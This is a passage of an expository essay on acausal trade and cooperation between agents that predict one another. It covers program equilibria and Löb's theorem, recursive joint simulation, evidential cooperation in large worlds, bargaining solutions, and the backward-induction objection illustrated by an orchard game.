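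Players who cannot consult each other might choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that this need not prevent cooperation. FairBot cooperates with the stopping simulation program if there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates. The simulation program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. A proof that the simulation program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. PrudentBot can also cooperate with the simulation program, but only if it is modified to accept opponents that defect against a constant defector with high probability instead of certainty.

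### Bounded proofs and Payor's lemma

FairBot as defined above is not strictly a program, because no procedure can always determine whether a statement has a proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that covers programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ.

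Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later described a program that looks for a proof of a weaker claim, that if it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate. When the opponent is a copy of the program, the two halves of this claim are the same statement, so the proof is easy and doesn't need Löb's theorem. The program also cooperates with FairBot.

Payor's lemma offers another short route to mutual cooperation. It says that if the axioms prove □(□P → P) → P, then they prove P. The derivation takes six lines:

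1. P → (□P → P). This holds for any P, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □P → □(□P → P). If the first half of line 1 has a proof, so does the second half.
3. □(□P → P) → P. This is the assumption.
4. □P → P. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P). Line 4 has just been proved, so there is a proof of it.
6. P. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

To apply the lemma, let P be the statement that both players cooperate. Suppose each player cooperates if she can prove that a proof of mutual cooperation would lead to mutual cooperation. Then a proof of □P → P makes both players cooperate. This is the assumption in line 3, so the lemma shows that both cooperate. The proof of Löb's theorem is longer and constructs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor's lemma needs no such sentence, but its assumption is stronger than that of Löb's theorem in that the players' rule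 has to refer to a proof about proofs.

### Simulating the whole game together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a device that simulates two artificial agents together before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The device copies their code, runs the game between the copies, and shows both agents the result.

A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation, because agents who have watched one know that they are real and that their moves can no longer affect each other, so they both defect. The device therefore gives the simulated agents a simulation of their own, and does the same for the agents in that simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run one, and the agents at that level must act without seeing a simulation. Agents at higher levels see every simulation below them before they act.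 Only the real agents' moves count towards the payoffs, and the simulated agents care only about those payoffs.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect in a simulation. An agent who has seen only cooperation can't tell whether she is real, and there is a 1% chance that she is. If she is real and defects, she earns 3. If she is simulated and defects, the agents above her see it and defect in response, so the real payoff is 1. Defecting therefore earns her an average of 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, while cooperating earns 2. An agent who always defects earns the same 1.02 against the stopping simulation when e is 0.01.

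Kovarik and colleagues proved that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which the chance of another round equals the chance that the device runs another simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. Results about repeated games therefore apply to this game too, including when there are three or more players. In the version they finished in 2026, they also considered an agent who wonders how many levels of simulation lie above her. Under most of the standard ways of assigning these probabilities, she should give the same odds as a player in a repeated game who wonders how many rounds remain.

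The result depends on the agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues think this is realistic in simple cases, such as two donors who give a trusted third party small programs that decide how much each will donate. Simulations would be much harder to disguise if the programs had to make payments from their owners' bank accounts, because the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

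The depth of the simulations must also be open-ended. If everyone knows the maximum depth, agents who see that many levels of simulation know they are real and defect. Agents one level down can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels level by level.

### Reading the code and paying for the prediction

All of these methods assume reliable access to the other player's program. Barasz and colleagues call the perfect exchange of source code one of the most artificial features of their model, and say that people's ability to read each other barely resembles it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggests that institutions come closer, because a government has published laws and a constitution that partly determine what it will do. Barasz and colleagues also regard governments and companies as closer analogues than individuals,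 but don't think the theorems apply to them straightforwardly.

Having another agent's code may not be enough to predict what it will do. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be difficult or impossible to prove how a large neural network will behave. Superficial checks are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

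An agent can simulate a program without interpreting its code. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, contrasts proving how an arbitrary program will behave, which is very challenging, with simulating it, which may take a long time. If an opponent needs a year of computing to reach its decision, a chain of ten runs could take ten years.

### Many stable outcomes

Players who can predict each other may still settle on an unfair or inefficient outcome. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are all the achievable payoffs that give both players at least 1.

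Suppose one program cooperates 60% of the time and requires the other to always cooperate, and both defect against any program that departs from this arrangement. With the payoffs used here, the first player earns 2.4 on average and the second earns 1.2. The second player fares badly but would get no more than 1 by refusing, so the arrangement is stable. A pair of programs that always defect is also stable.

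No program does best against every opponent. For any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues showed that even among programs that decide purely by proofs about behaviour, if two ever act differently, some third program will cooperate with the first and defect against the second. They doubt that such opponents would arise naturally, but have no formal argument to rule them out.

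### When one party can predict too much

Greater predictive power can make an agent worse off. In a version of Newcomb's problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has little computing power and the agent has enough to simulate him. Before choosing, she runs the simulation and learns whether he has filled the opaque box. Taking both boxes then gives her $1,000 more either way, so she takes both, even if she follows EDT. The predictor can't simulate her, but he can follow this reasoning and predict that she will take both, so he leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000. An agent who couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

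The same problem could prevent a trade between a simple civilisation A and a far more capable civilisation B. B may be able to work out exactly what A has done, but once B knows, it does better by keeping its resources. If A can follow that much of B's reasoning, A will expect nothing from B and withhold its own resources. B could gain by following a rule simple enough for A to predict, but it would need a reason to stick to that rule after learning what A did.

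Barasz and colleagues found a related limit for programs that use proofs. They defined a series of increasingly slow and complicated versions of FairBot, each of which cooperates if it can prove that its partner will cooperate. If a program of the logical type they studied defects against a partner that always defects, it will also fail to cooperate with versions far enough along the series. Whether two agents can trade therefore depends partly on how well their methods of reasoning match.

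### Arguments or simulations

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch prefers reasoning to simulation partly because reasoning avoids the regress. A nested simulation has to run before the outer one can finish, whereas an argument can refer to another argument without carrying it out, as the FairBot proof and Payor's lemma do. Critch concludes that A and B could each write an argument about the other that confirms itself in a few steps.

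This is a persuasive answer to the regress, but it doesn't show that the arguments would be easy to find. The derivation takes only six lines once somebody has established the assumption of Payor's lemma for the two civilisations. Establishing it means proving something about how an entire civilisation makes decisions, which could be far harder than the derivation itself.

A reviewer writing beneath Critch's post agrees that abstract reasoning describes acausal trade better than literal simulation does. But the reviewer is "very much unconvinced" that logical proof is the right mathematical model, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows a natural way to extend these results far beyond FairBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer expects superrationality to have some other mathematical justification.

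Filan and Oesterheld interpret the proofs more loosely, as a model of agents who have good reasons, but not strict proofs, for their beliefs about each other. That would make the results relevant to more agents. But Löb's theorem concerns formal proof, and Filan says he doesn't know whether something similar holds for ordinary well-founded beliefs.

### From program games to acausal trade

The program equilibria described here work through causal influence, so they are not in themselves examples of acausal trade. A player who submits FairBot causes the other program to receive FairBot's code and respond to it. A follower of CDT who knows that her opponent has submitted FairBot would therefore submit a program that cooperates with it, because this causes her to earn 2 instead of 1.

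Recursive joint simulation also gives agents a causal reason to cooperate. Kovarik and colleagues stress that an agent cooperates in their game because the other agent may observe her move in a simulation. She doesn't need to accept any disputed view about Newcomb's problem, whereas superrational cooperation generally requires the reasoning that favours taking one box.

The logical results come closer to acausal trade. Löb's theorem doesn't depend on how the two FairBots obtained each other's code, so the proof would also work if A and B had each worked out an accurate description of the other without contact. It shows that their mutual dependence would be coherent and that they could recognise it in finitely many steps. The stopping simulation shows the same for civilisations that can run each other's decision procedures.

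But A and B would still each have to obtain such a description of the other, and each would need a reason to act on what it worked out. In a program game, the players choose their programs before the programs meet, and FairBot then cooperates because its code makes it do so. A civilisation that has worked out B's rule, however, still has to decide whether to make the paperclips, and by CDT it should keep the metal. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and they answer "no, not yet".

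## What shrinks the gains: unknown partners, weak dependence and disputed terms

In the example so far, civilisations A and B each know that the other exists. In practice, A would have to guess whether B exists, what B wants, and whether B would act on a prediction about a civilisation it cannot see, and it might be wrong about any of these.

Let r be the probability that a suitable partner exists. If there is no such partner, A's gift costs c and brings nothing back, so giving is worthwhile only when

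r × (p1 − p0) × b > c.

Take b = 10 and c = 2 as before, and suppose the dependence is 0.8. If A is certain of its partner (r = 1), it loses 2 units by giving and gains an expected 8. At r = 0.1 the expected gain is only 0.8, so A should keep its metal. Trade is worthwhile only when r is above 0.25.

That threshold is hard to meet because B must exist, want something A can make, and be willing to trade in this way. If A gives each of these a 60% chance, assuming the others hold, r is about 0.22 and the trade fails. B must also apply the same test to A, using its own estimates.

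A can improve its prospects by making something that several possible partners want. Suppose ten civilisations would each respond to the same paperclips, and each has a 10% chance of existing. The expected benefits then add up to 8 units, the same as from one partner that certainly exists.

### Agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong modelled this kind of uncertainty in a 2017 series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He imagined separate rooms, each of which may or may not contain an agent. Each agent has its own goal and acts only in its own room, but it can give up some progress towards its goal to advance another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

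Armstrong left out the case of infinitely many rooms, because there is no agreed way to compare outcomes across them. He also left out agreements that agents might have made before knowing which agent they would be. If agents honoured such agreements, they might all pursue a single combined goal.

In a post called "Double decrease", he argued that when agents are unsure whether the other exists, both give less. Suppose two agents are in mirror-image positions. Helping takes little from the giver at first, but further help takes more and more, so an agent that gives x units loses x²/2 in total. If both are certain that the other exists, the best arrangement is for each to give 1 unit. Each then loses ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

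Now suppose each agent thinks there is only a probability q that the other exists. If both would give x, each expects to gain qx − x²/2. This is highest when x = q, where it equals q²/2.

| Probability that the other exists | Amount each gives | Cost | Expected help received | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

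Halving the probability q that the partner exists cuts the gain to a quarter. The partner is less likely to be there, and if it is, it gives less because it has the same doubts. But the trade never stops, because the agents can always make their gifts smaller. If they could only give a whole unit or nothing, the expected gain would be q − ½, and they would have no reason to trade once q fell to ½.

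In larger groups, the effect of losing a partner depends on whether an agent can help several others at once with fewer resources than it would need to help them separately. If it can't, each agent gains another ½ for every additional partner and loses only that ½ when one drops out. If it can, losing one member also reduces what the remaining members give each other. Members might drop out, for example, because they have incompatible ideas of a fair deal or because somebody designed them not to trade.

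Armstrong concluded that the main obstacles to acausal trade are practical. He thought a huge number of possible agents might make up for them, but warned that these partners exist only in the trader's head, so the trader could easily be biased or mistaken about them.

### Simulating possible partners

An advanced civilisation might reduce its uncertainty about other civilisations by simulating how they develop. In 2026 Tom Davidson argued in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that simulating a world like ours would be useful for this because it would show who holds power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, what they value, and whether they want to trade. Even someone who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell the results to neighbours who wanted to trade with distant civilisations.

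A commenter on Davidson's post replied that nobody has a sound enough decision theory to be sure that acausal trade happens. The people running a simulation might follow a theory that rejects such trade, or find that the simulated world has nothing they want.

The commenter also argued that there may be far too many civilisations to simulate, so a trader could only study a sample and base its gifts on what is typical. A civilisation outside the sample would then receive the same benefits whether or not it contributed. If enough civilisations therefore chose not to contribute, the system of trade could collapse.

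One participant in the same discussion points out in reply that more civilisations also means more simulators. If every civilisation simulates a million others, then each is simulated a million times on average, however many there are. Each could reward only the civilisations it has simulated, and only if they do the same for those they simulate. This arrangement could be stable, but the participant leaves open whether civilisations could reach it without any contact.

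### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld proposed a form of cooperation, now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), that doesn't require finding or simulating a particular partner. It combines superrationality with a claim about physics. The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, and contains many civilisations that we can never observe. Some of their inhabitants probably think about problems like this one much as we do, but want different things. If a person here decides to help distant agents achieve their goals whenever she can do so with little sacrifice, her decision is evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere will do the same.

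In a large enough universe, some suitable partner almost certainly exists. We are then uncertain about how common different kinds of agents are and how much their choices depend on ours.

In ECL, the agent that A helps need not be the one that helps A. Suppose A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, but none of this holds in reverse. If A adopts the rule "help those whose choices are evidence about mine", it will help C. A's choice is also evidence that B has adopted the same rule, which would lead B to help A. A would gain nothing from the opposite rule, "help those about whom my choice is evidence", because B would then help C.

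*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats ECL as a special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on their similarity instead of simulating one another. Treutlein thinks humans might be able to take part in ECL, but that trade through simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

### How the gains fall with belief in other agents

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. Each player knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, but has only probabilities for the types of the others. The model also assumes that each player values the universe by adding up the value of what happens in its separate parts. This excludes, for example, a player who cares about the average happiness of all beings.

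When there are many players, what one player does in its own part of the universe hardly affects its total. What matters is what all the others do. Suppose there are only two types, and that all the players' choices go together. A compromise then benefits type A if

(share of others who are type B) × (what each of them gives) > (share of others who are type A) × (what each of them gives up).

The right-hand side appears because A is not the only civilisation of its type. If A makes paperclips in a way that leaves animals somewhat worse off, others like A do the same, and A cares about their animals too. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 2, the compromise is worthwhile if more than one in six of the other civilisations are type B.

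Doubts about whether other players reason in the right way have the same effect as changing these shares. Doubts that apply equally to both types reduce both sides of the comparison by the same proportion, so compromise remains worthwhile. But A might reasonably be more confident that civilisations with its own values reason as it does than that type B does. That reduces the weight of type B and makes compromise less attractive.

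Treutlein then works through examples in which two types have equal resources and can spend them on either type's goal. Each extra unit spent achieves less than the one before, with value growing as the square root of the resources spent in one example and as their logarithm in another. The table applies Treutlein's formulas to three levels of belief in the other type. Each gain is the increase over what a type would expect if every player pursued only its own goal.

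| Probability that another player is of the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm, 100 units of resources | Gain, logarithm, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |

In the square-root case, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the belief, as in Armstrong's model. With logarithmic value and a billion units, the gain falls much more slowly as the belief weakens. A civilisation that rich can give away a large part of its resources and lose little of what it values, so even an unlikely partner is worth helping. The logarithmic example comes from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which getting the gains from cooperation matters far more than how people divide them.

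How much trade remains therefore depends heavily on how quickly additional resources lose value. There is little evidence about this rate for distant civilisations. When the belief is 10%, the gains in the table range from 0.6% to 9%.

### Agreeing on terms without negotiating

Even if A and B both want to trade, they may disagree about how much each should give. They can't make offers, so each has to work out terms that it expects the other to reach independently.

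Oesterheld argued that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number measuring how well an outcome serves someone's goals. Treutlein proved a version of this claim, showing that players who use different weights always miss some possible gains if utilities add up across the universe and the available trade-offs change smoothly.

An example with two players, Alice and Bob, shows why. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of utility for each unit of resources either player spends on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, so spending s units on it in one place gives him √(2s) units of utility. If each player spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob gets about 3.16.

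Suppose Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goal while Bob spends 3 on it. Alice gets 11 and Bob gets about 3.86. If each spent 2 units on Bob's goal instead, Alice would still get 11 but Bob would get 4. The uneven split is wasteful because Alice's goal loses more for each small gain to Bob in one place than in the other. When both players use the same weights, these losses are equal.

This still doesn't determine what the weights should be. Oesterheld suggested scaling each player's utilities so that they have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than having no deal. In one example, this scaling selects an outcome that gives one player 3 more than she would get without cooperating and the other player 1 less. A player who could foresee this loss would refuse to take part.

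Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. John Nash derived it from a few general requirements. For example, no other outcome may make one player better off without making another worse off, and changing the units of a player's utility must not affect the result. Treutlein suggests that players could settle on this solution as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. In the example, Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

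But there are other plausible solutions, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most that each player could gain. Under that rule, Alice and Bob would each spend about 2.02 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02. If Alice followed the Nash solution and Bob followed Kalai–Smorodinsky, Alice would get about 11.13 and Bob about 3.93. Both would still do much better than without a deal, so a small disagreement about fairness need not ruin a trade. But if the disagreement is so large that Alice spends 1.85 units on Bob's goal and he spends less than that on hers, she would have been better off not trading.

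The players must also agree on what would happen without a deal, because they measure their gains against that outcome. The obvious baseline is each agent pursuing its own goals, though agents with different options may disagree about what counts as doing nothing. An agent might also try to improve its terms by committing to a demand before the others do.

With more than two players, some may prefer a separate deal. Treutlein shows that the Nash bargaining solution sometimes gives a group of players less than they could secure by leaving. When two players can benefit each other through actions that harm a third, there may be no deal that keeps those two from leaving and is also at least as good for the third player as no cooperation.

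### Beliefs that could support a deal

If players treat each other's choices as independent, they have no reason to keep to any of these terms, because each does best by pursuing her own goal. Treutlein therefore uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This assigns probabilities to combinations of everyone's actions so that every action a player has some chance of taking is at least as good for her as the alternatives, given what each action would tell her about the others.

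Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. If both players are certain to cooperate, it is unclear what a player should believe about the other if she defects. Spohn's solution is to consider beliefs that give defection a tiny probability. Suppose that under these beliefs, when one player defects, the other nearly always does too. With the payoffs used earlier, a player then expects about 2 if she cooperates and about 1 if she defects, so she cooperates.

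Treutlein proved that any outcome at least as good for every player as an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution when the players measure their gains from an ordinary equilibrium. The result shows that beliefs supporting ECL can be consistent, but it also covers many other divisions of the gains. It gives no reason to think that real agents hold such beliefs or would settle on the same division.

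### Whether human choices are evidence about distant agents

The weakest premise of ECL is that one person's choice is evidence about the choices of agents who are very different from her. Exact copies of her are no use as trading partners, because they already want what she wants. She needs partners with different values whose decisions still vary with hers.

Hofstadter's experiment is not very encouraging, since even his twenty friends split fourteen to six over the same game. Distant civilisations would presumably have much less in common than his friends did.

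Defenders of ECL reply that the dependence can be very small if there are enough agents. In Oesterheld's twenty-player game, each player chooses between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5. Cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that each of the others cooperates by more than about 13 percentage points. With a million players, an increase of three in a million would be enough, because 999,999 × $2 × 0.000003 is about $6, more than the $5 given up.

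Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. If the chances are independent, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, someone who thinks she has only a small chance of influencing any particular agent in this sense can be confident of influencing many in total.

This argument fails if the chances rise and fall together. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that her choice is evidence about everyone's choice, and otherwise it is evidence about nobody's. Adding more agents would then raise the stakes without making it more likely that she influences anyone. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, argue that she should still cooperate, because even a small probability that EDT is correct can outweigh everything else when so much depends on it. Defenders of ECL are often uncomfortable relying on this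 argument. They also consider it unnecessary, because they think her influence is unlikely to be all or nothing.

The reply about large numbers also assumes that the average dependence is above zero. If cooperating were evidence that each of a million agents was three in a million less likely to cooperate, the expected number of cooperators would fall by three, as much as it would rise if the dependence were positive. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the case for its being positive rests on the claim that similar reasoning leads to similar choices. That claim is strong for near-copies, but ECL needs it for less similar agents, for whom it is weaker.

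Another objection is that no two civilisations face the same options, and none of those options is labelled "cooperate". Someone who gives to charity may therefore learn nothing about what a distant civilisation does with its stars. Defenders reply that many agents could make the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. They concede that uncertainty about what counts as cooperating makes ECL less valuable, but doubt that it makes ECL worthless.

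Knowledge can also remove the dependence, as the postal worker's forecasts did in Oesterheld's game. If a distant superintelligence already knew what we would do, it would have no reason of this kind to help us.

Treutlein acknowledges a deeper difficulty, which is that a person has to know before she chooses what her choice would show about agents who are similar but not identical to her. That requires working out how they would decide, while they are trying to work out the same thing about her. She can't settle her beliefs first and then choose, because those beliefs are partly about her own choice. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, linked this problem to why he felt "skeptical about ECL having practical implications for humans".

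### Norms instead of pairwise deals

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch proposes that civilisations should think less about individual partners and more about norms that nearly all civilisations could accept. A civilisation would then not need to know whether B exists or likes paperclips. It would ask which rules any civilisation would want others to follow, and could refuse to trade with civilisations that broke those rules.

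He thinks the most likely candidates are norms about respecting boundaries. A boundary here is anything that separates a system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. A civilisation would therefore need consent before visiting another's planet or filling its surroundings with copies of itself.

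Critch argues that people already look for norms of this kind when they do moral philosophy. When someone asks whether beings who reflect on a norm would support it, and supports it if they would, her reasoning has the same form as Payor's lemma and doesn't lead to a regress. Critch also expects the norms to allow civilisations time to work out the norms and to disagree about them, since nearly everyone would want that.

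The reviewer commenting on Critch's post agrees that it makes sense to think about the whole community of traders, but doubts that human morality is a good guide to its norms. Human moral philosophy reflects human biases and conditions on Earth, and most other civilisations might, for example, have a norm against logarithmic spirals. The reviewer finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but notes that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to support it. Powerful agents may also have less reason to follow such norms, because they have less to fear from others. It is unclear whom the norms would protect, since other civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to count, or might already regard them as defectors because of how they treat animals.

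A commenter on another copy of *Acausal normalcy* connects Critch's norms with ECL. If all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum, there is a single best compromise morality, and an agent's own values should have very little effect on what it does. The commenter asks whether there is also a single best set of acausal norms. Critch's examples are much less specific than a weighted sum, which makes them easier for strangers to agree on but leaves largely open how much anyone should give.

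Critch returned to how strangers might agree in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He begins with two people who have to meet in Paris but cannot contact each other. Both are likely to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious answer. If ten strangers join the game, each player can be more confident that the most obvious answer will also be the most common one. More players then think the journey is worth making, which raises everyone's confidence further. This is the reverse of Armstrong's double decrease, and Critch notes that it starts only if the players are already confident enough.

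He then replaces the meeting place with a moral question. In his example, members of every kind of successful civilisation must say whether lying is good or bad, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. A practice is "Schelling-good" if the most common answer would be "good". Critch stresses that calling a practice Schelling-good is a claim about what such a population would say, not about whether the practice is good.

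The players in this game all want to give the same answer. Acausal traders have a reason to deviate from a shared norm, because each would prefer to let the others bear its costs. They may learn which norm to follow by agreeing on the answer, but they would still need some dependence between their choices to make following it worthwhile.

The answer may also depend on the question's wording. A comment on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a hypothetical civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders. Its members might agree that "stealing is bad" is the most likely common answer, but think the question combines two very different things, stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. If asked about each separately, they might expect most civilisations to condemn only the first.

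## The objection that a later agent cannot change an earlier choice

Unlike the distant civilisations described so far, which never learn what the other side did, an agent who acts after another usually learns what the earlier agent chose. This makes the exchange look pointless to him. The objection has five steps.

1. By the time the later agent acts, the earlier agent has already predicted his conduct and made her choice.
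2. Nothing he does now can affect her prediction or her choice.
3. Rewarding or punishing her would cost him something.
4. He therefore gains nothing by rewarding or punishing her, so he does neither.
5. An earlier agent who sees this expects neither, so she has no reason to help for the sake of a reward or to avoid a punishment.

The argument assumes that the later agent has no other motive. If he enjoyed repaying kindness, or wanted a good reputation among people who might help him in future, he would have an ordinary reason to reward the earlier choice. It also assumes that he knows he is real. If he might be a simulation that the earlier agent is running to predict him, he can't be sure that she has already chosen.

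### A game in two stages

Suppose a woman can plant an orchard on land that a man she has never met will one day own. Planting costs her 3 units, and the fruit will be worth 10 to him. Once he has the land, he can send her a payment that costs him 2 and is worth 5 to her. She can't make an agreement with him beforehand, but she can try to predict what he will do.

Both the help and the reward work by ordinary causation. The trees produce his fruit, and his money reaches her. But he pays her too late to influence her decision to plant.

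| | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| **She doesn't plant, he doesn't pay** | 0 | 0 |
| **She doesn't plant, he pays** | 5 | −2 |
| **She plants, he doesn't pay** | −3 | 10 |
| **She plants, he pays** | 2 | 8 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting from the last move and assuming that each player does what is best for them at the time. If the planter has planted, the owner gets 10 by keeping his money and 8 by paying. If she hasn't, he gets 0 by keeping it and −2 by paying. He therefore keeps his money either way. The planter can work this out, so she expects to lose 3 if she plants and nothing if she doesn't. She doesn't plant, and both get 0, although planting and payment would have given her 2 and him 8.

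A small chance of payment wouldn't change her mind. If he never pays unless she plants, the earlier condition for giving is met only if the chance of payment is above 3/5, and backward induction puts that chance at zero.

In another version of the example, the owner can punish her instead of paying her. If he finds no orchard, he can sue her for neglecting the land, which costs him 1 and her 5. If she were certain he would sue, she would plant, because losing 3 is better than losing 5. But once he has found the land bare, he gets 0 by leaving her alone and −1 by suing, and a lawsuit won't give him the fruit he missed. So he doesn't sue. She foresees this and doesn't plant, and the result is again (0, 0).

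This reasoning combines three different objections. They have different weaknesses, so an answer to one may leave the others standing.

### No effect on the past

In its causal form, the objection is that paying has no good effect for the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of causal decision theory (CDT), due to Robert Stalnaker, that uses the probabilities of statements of the form "if I did this, that would be so". Let h be the probability that the woman planted. Since the owner's payment can't influence her, "if I paid, she would have planted" and "if I didn't pay, she would have planted" both have probability h. Paying is worth 10h − 2 to him, and keeping his money is worth 10h. Whatever h is, he loses 2 by paying, so it makes no difference whether he has seen the land yet.

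A causal theorist can admit that the owner would have done better as the kind of person who pays. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she may say that in Newcomb's problem it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is itself irrational. She judges the act by the agent's current circumstances, even if his failure to prepare put him there.

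### No good news left

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it matters whether the owner has seen the land. Suppose he must decide whether to pay before he sees it. The woman predicts his choice with 90% accuracy, and she plants if and only if she predicts that he will pay. His expected payoff is then 7 if he pays and 1 if he keeps his money, the same as civilisation A's with an equally accurate partner, so a follower of EDT pays.

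Once he has seen the orchard, he assigns it probability 1 whether or not he pays. He ends up with 8 if he pays and 10 if he doesn't, so a follower of EDT now keeps the money. Seeing the orchard reduces the dependence between her planting and his paying from 0.8 to zero. The postal worker's forecasts removed the reason to cooperate in Oesterheld's game in the same way.

| | Before he sees the land | After he sees an orchard |
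|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Keeps his money (10h against 10h − 2) | Keeps his money (10 against 8) |
| **EDT** | Pays (7 against 1) | Keeps his money (10 against 8) |

There is also an argument that he should ignore the evidence even before he looks. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* gives a version for Newcomb's problem, based on Nozick. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes, whatever it contained. Plausibly, you should do now what you know you would do with better information. Similarly, the owner knows he would keep his money whether he saw an orchard or weeds, so perhaps he should keep it without looking.

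A follower of EDT can reply that looking changes the decision. Before the owner looks, paying would be good news about the land. Once he has looked, paying can't give him that news, so his preference at that point doesn't show that the news had no value before he looked.

### Promises and threats that nobody believes

The game-theoretic form of the objection is that the planter cannot reasonably expect the owner to pay. Even if he could tell her that he would, she would have no reason to believe him, because he would be better off breaking his word. Game theorists say that such a promise is not credible.

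The economist Thomas Schelling made credibility a central subject of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but once he is free he has no reason to keep the promise. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. This would give him a reason to stay silent after his release.

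The owner could solve his problem in a similar way if he could act early enough. Suppose that before the woman chooses, he leaves 3 units with a lawyer, on the condition that he loses them if she plants and he doesn't pay. After she plants, paying leaves him with 8 and refusing leaves him with 7, so he pays. She can foresee this, so she plants. A causal theorist accepts such a commitment because it affects her choice. But the owner can't use this solution if he is born after she chooses, or if he has no way to let her know about the deposit.

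Schelling also pointed out that a promise costs something when it works, while a threat costs something when it fails. The owner has to pay 2 if the woman plants because she expects a payment, but he never has to sue if she plants because she fears a lawsuit.

Because of this difference, only planting under threat of a lawsuit is a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, as in a program equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. When the woman plants in return for payment, the owner would gain 2 by switching to a strategy of never paying. When she plants under threat of a lawsuit, she would lose 2 more by not planting, and the owner would gain nothing by dropping a threat that he never has to carry out.

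The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. Each player's strategy must be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players don't expect to reach. The owner's plan to sue fails this test, because he wouldn't sue if he found the land bare. Equilibria that pass are called subgame perfect. In each version of the orchard game, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is the one in which the woman does nothing and the owner neither pays nor sues.

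Repeating the game doesn't necessarily give an agent reason to punish. In a 1978 paper, Selten imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns that faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. A price war would hurt both sides, but early price wars might frighten off later competitors. In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store won't fight there. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't frighten the twentieth competitor, so the store won't fight there either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten accepted the logic but said that he would still try to deter competitors if he played the game himself.

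### What the two sides disagree about

Nobody in this debate needs to claim that the future causes the past, and Drescher expressly denied it. Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* argues that people can "control" (his quotation marks) past events they have no causal interaction with. His main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs that receive the same inputs. Each can settle what its twin writes on a whiteboard light-years away, although no signal passes between them.

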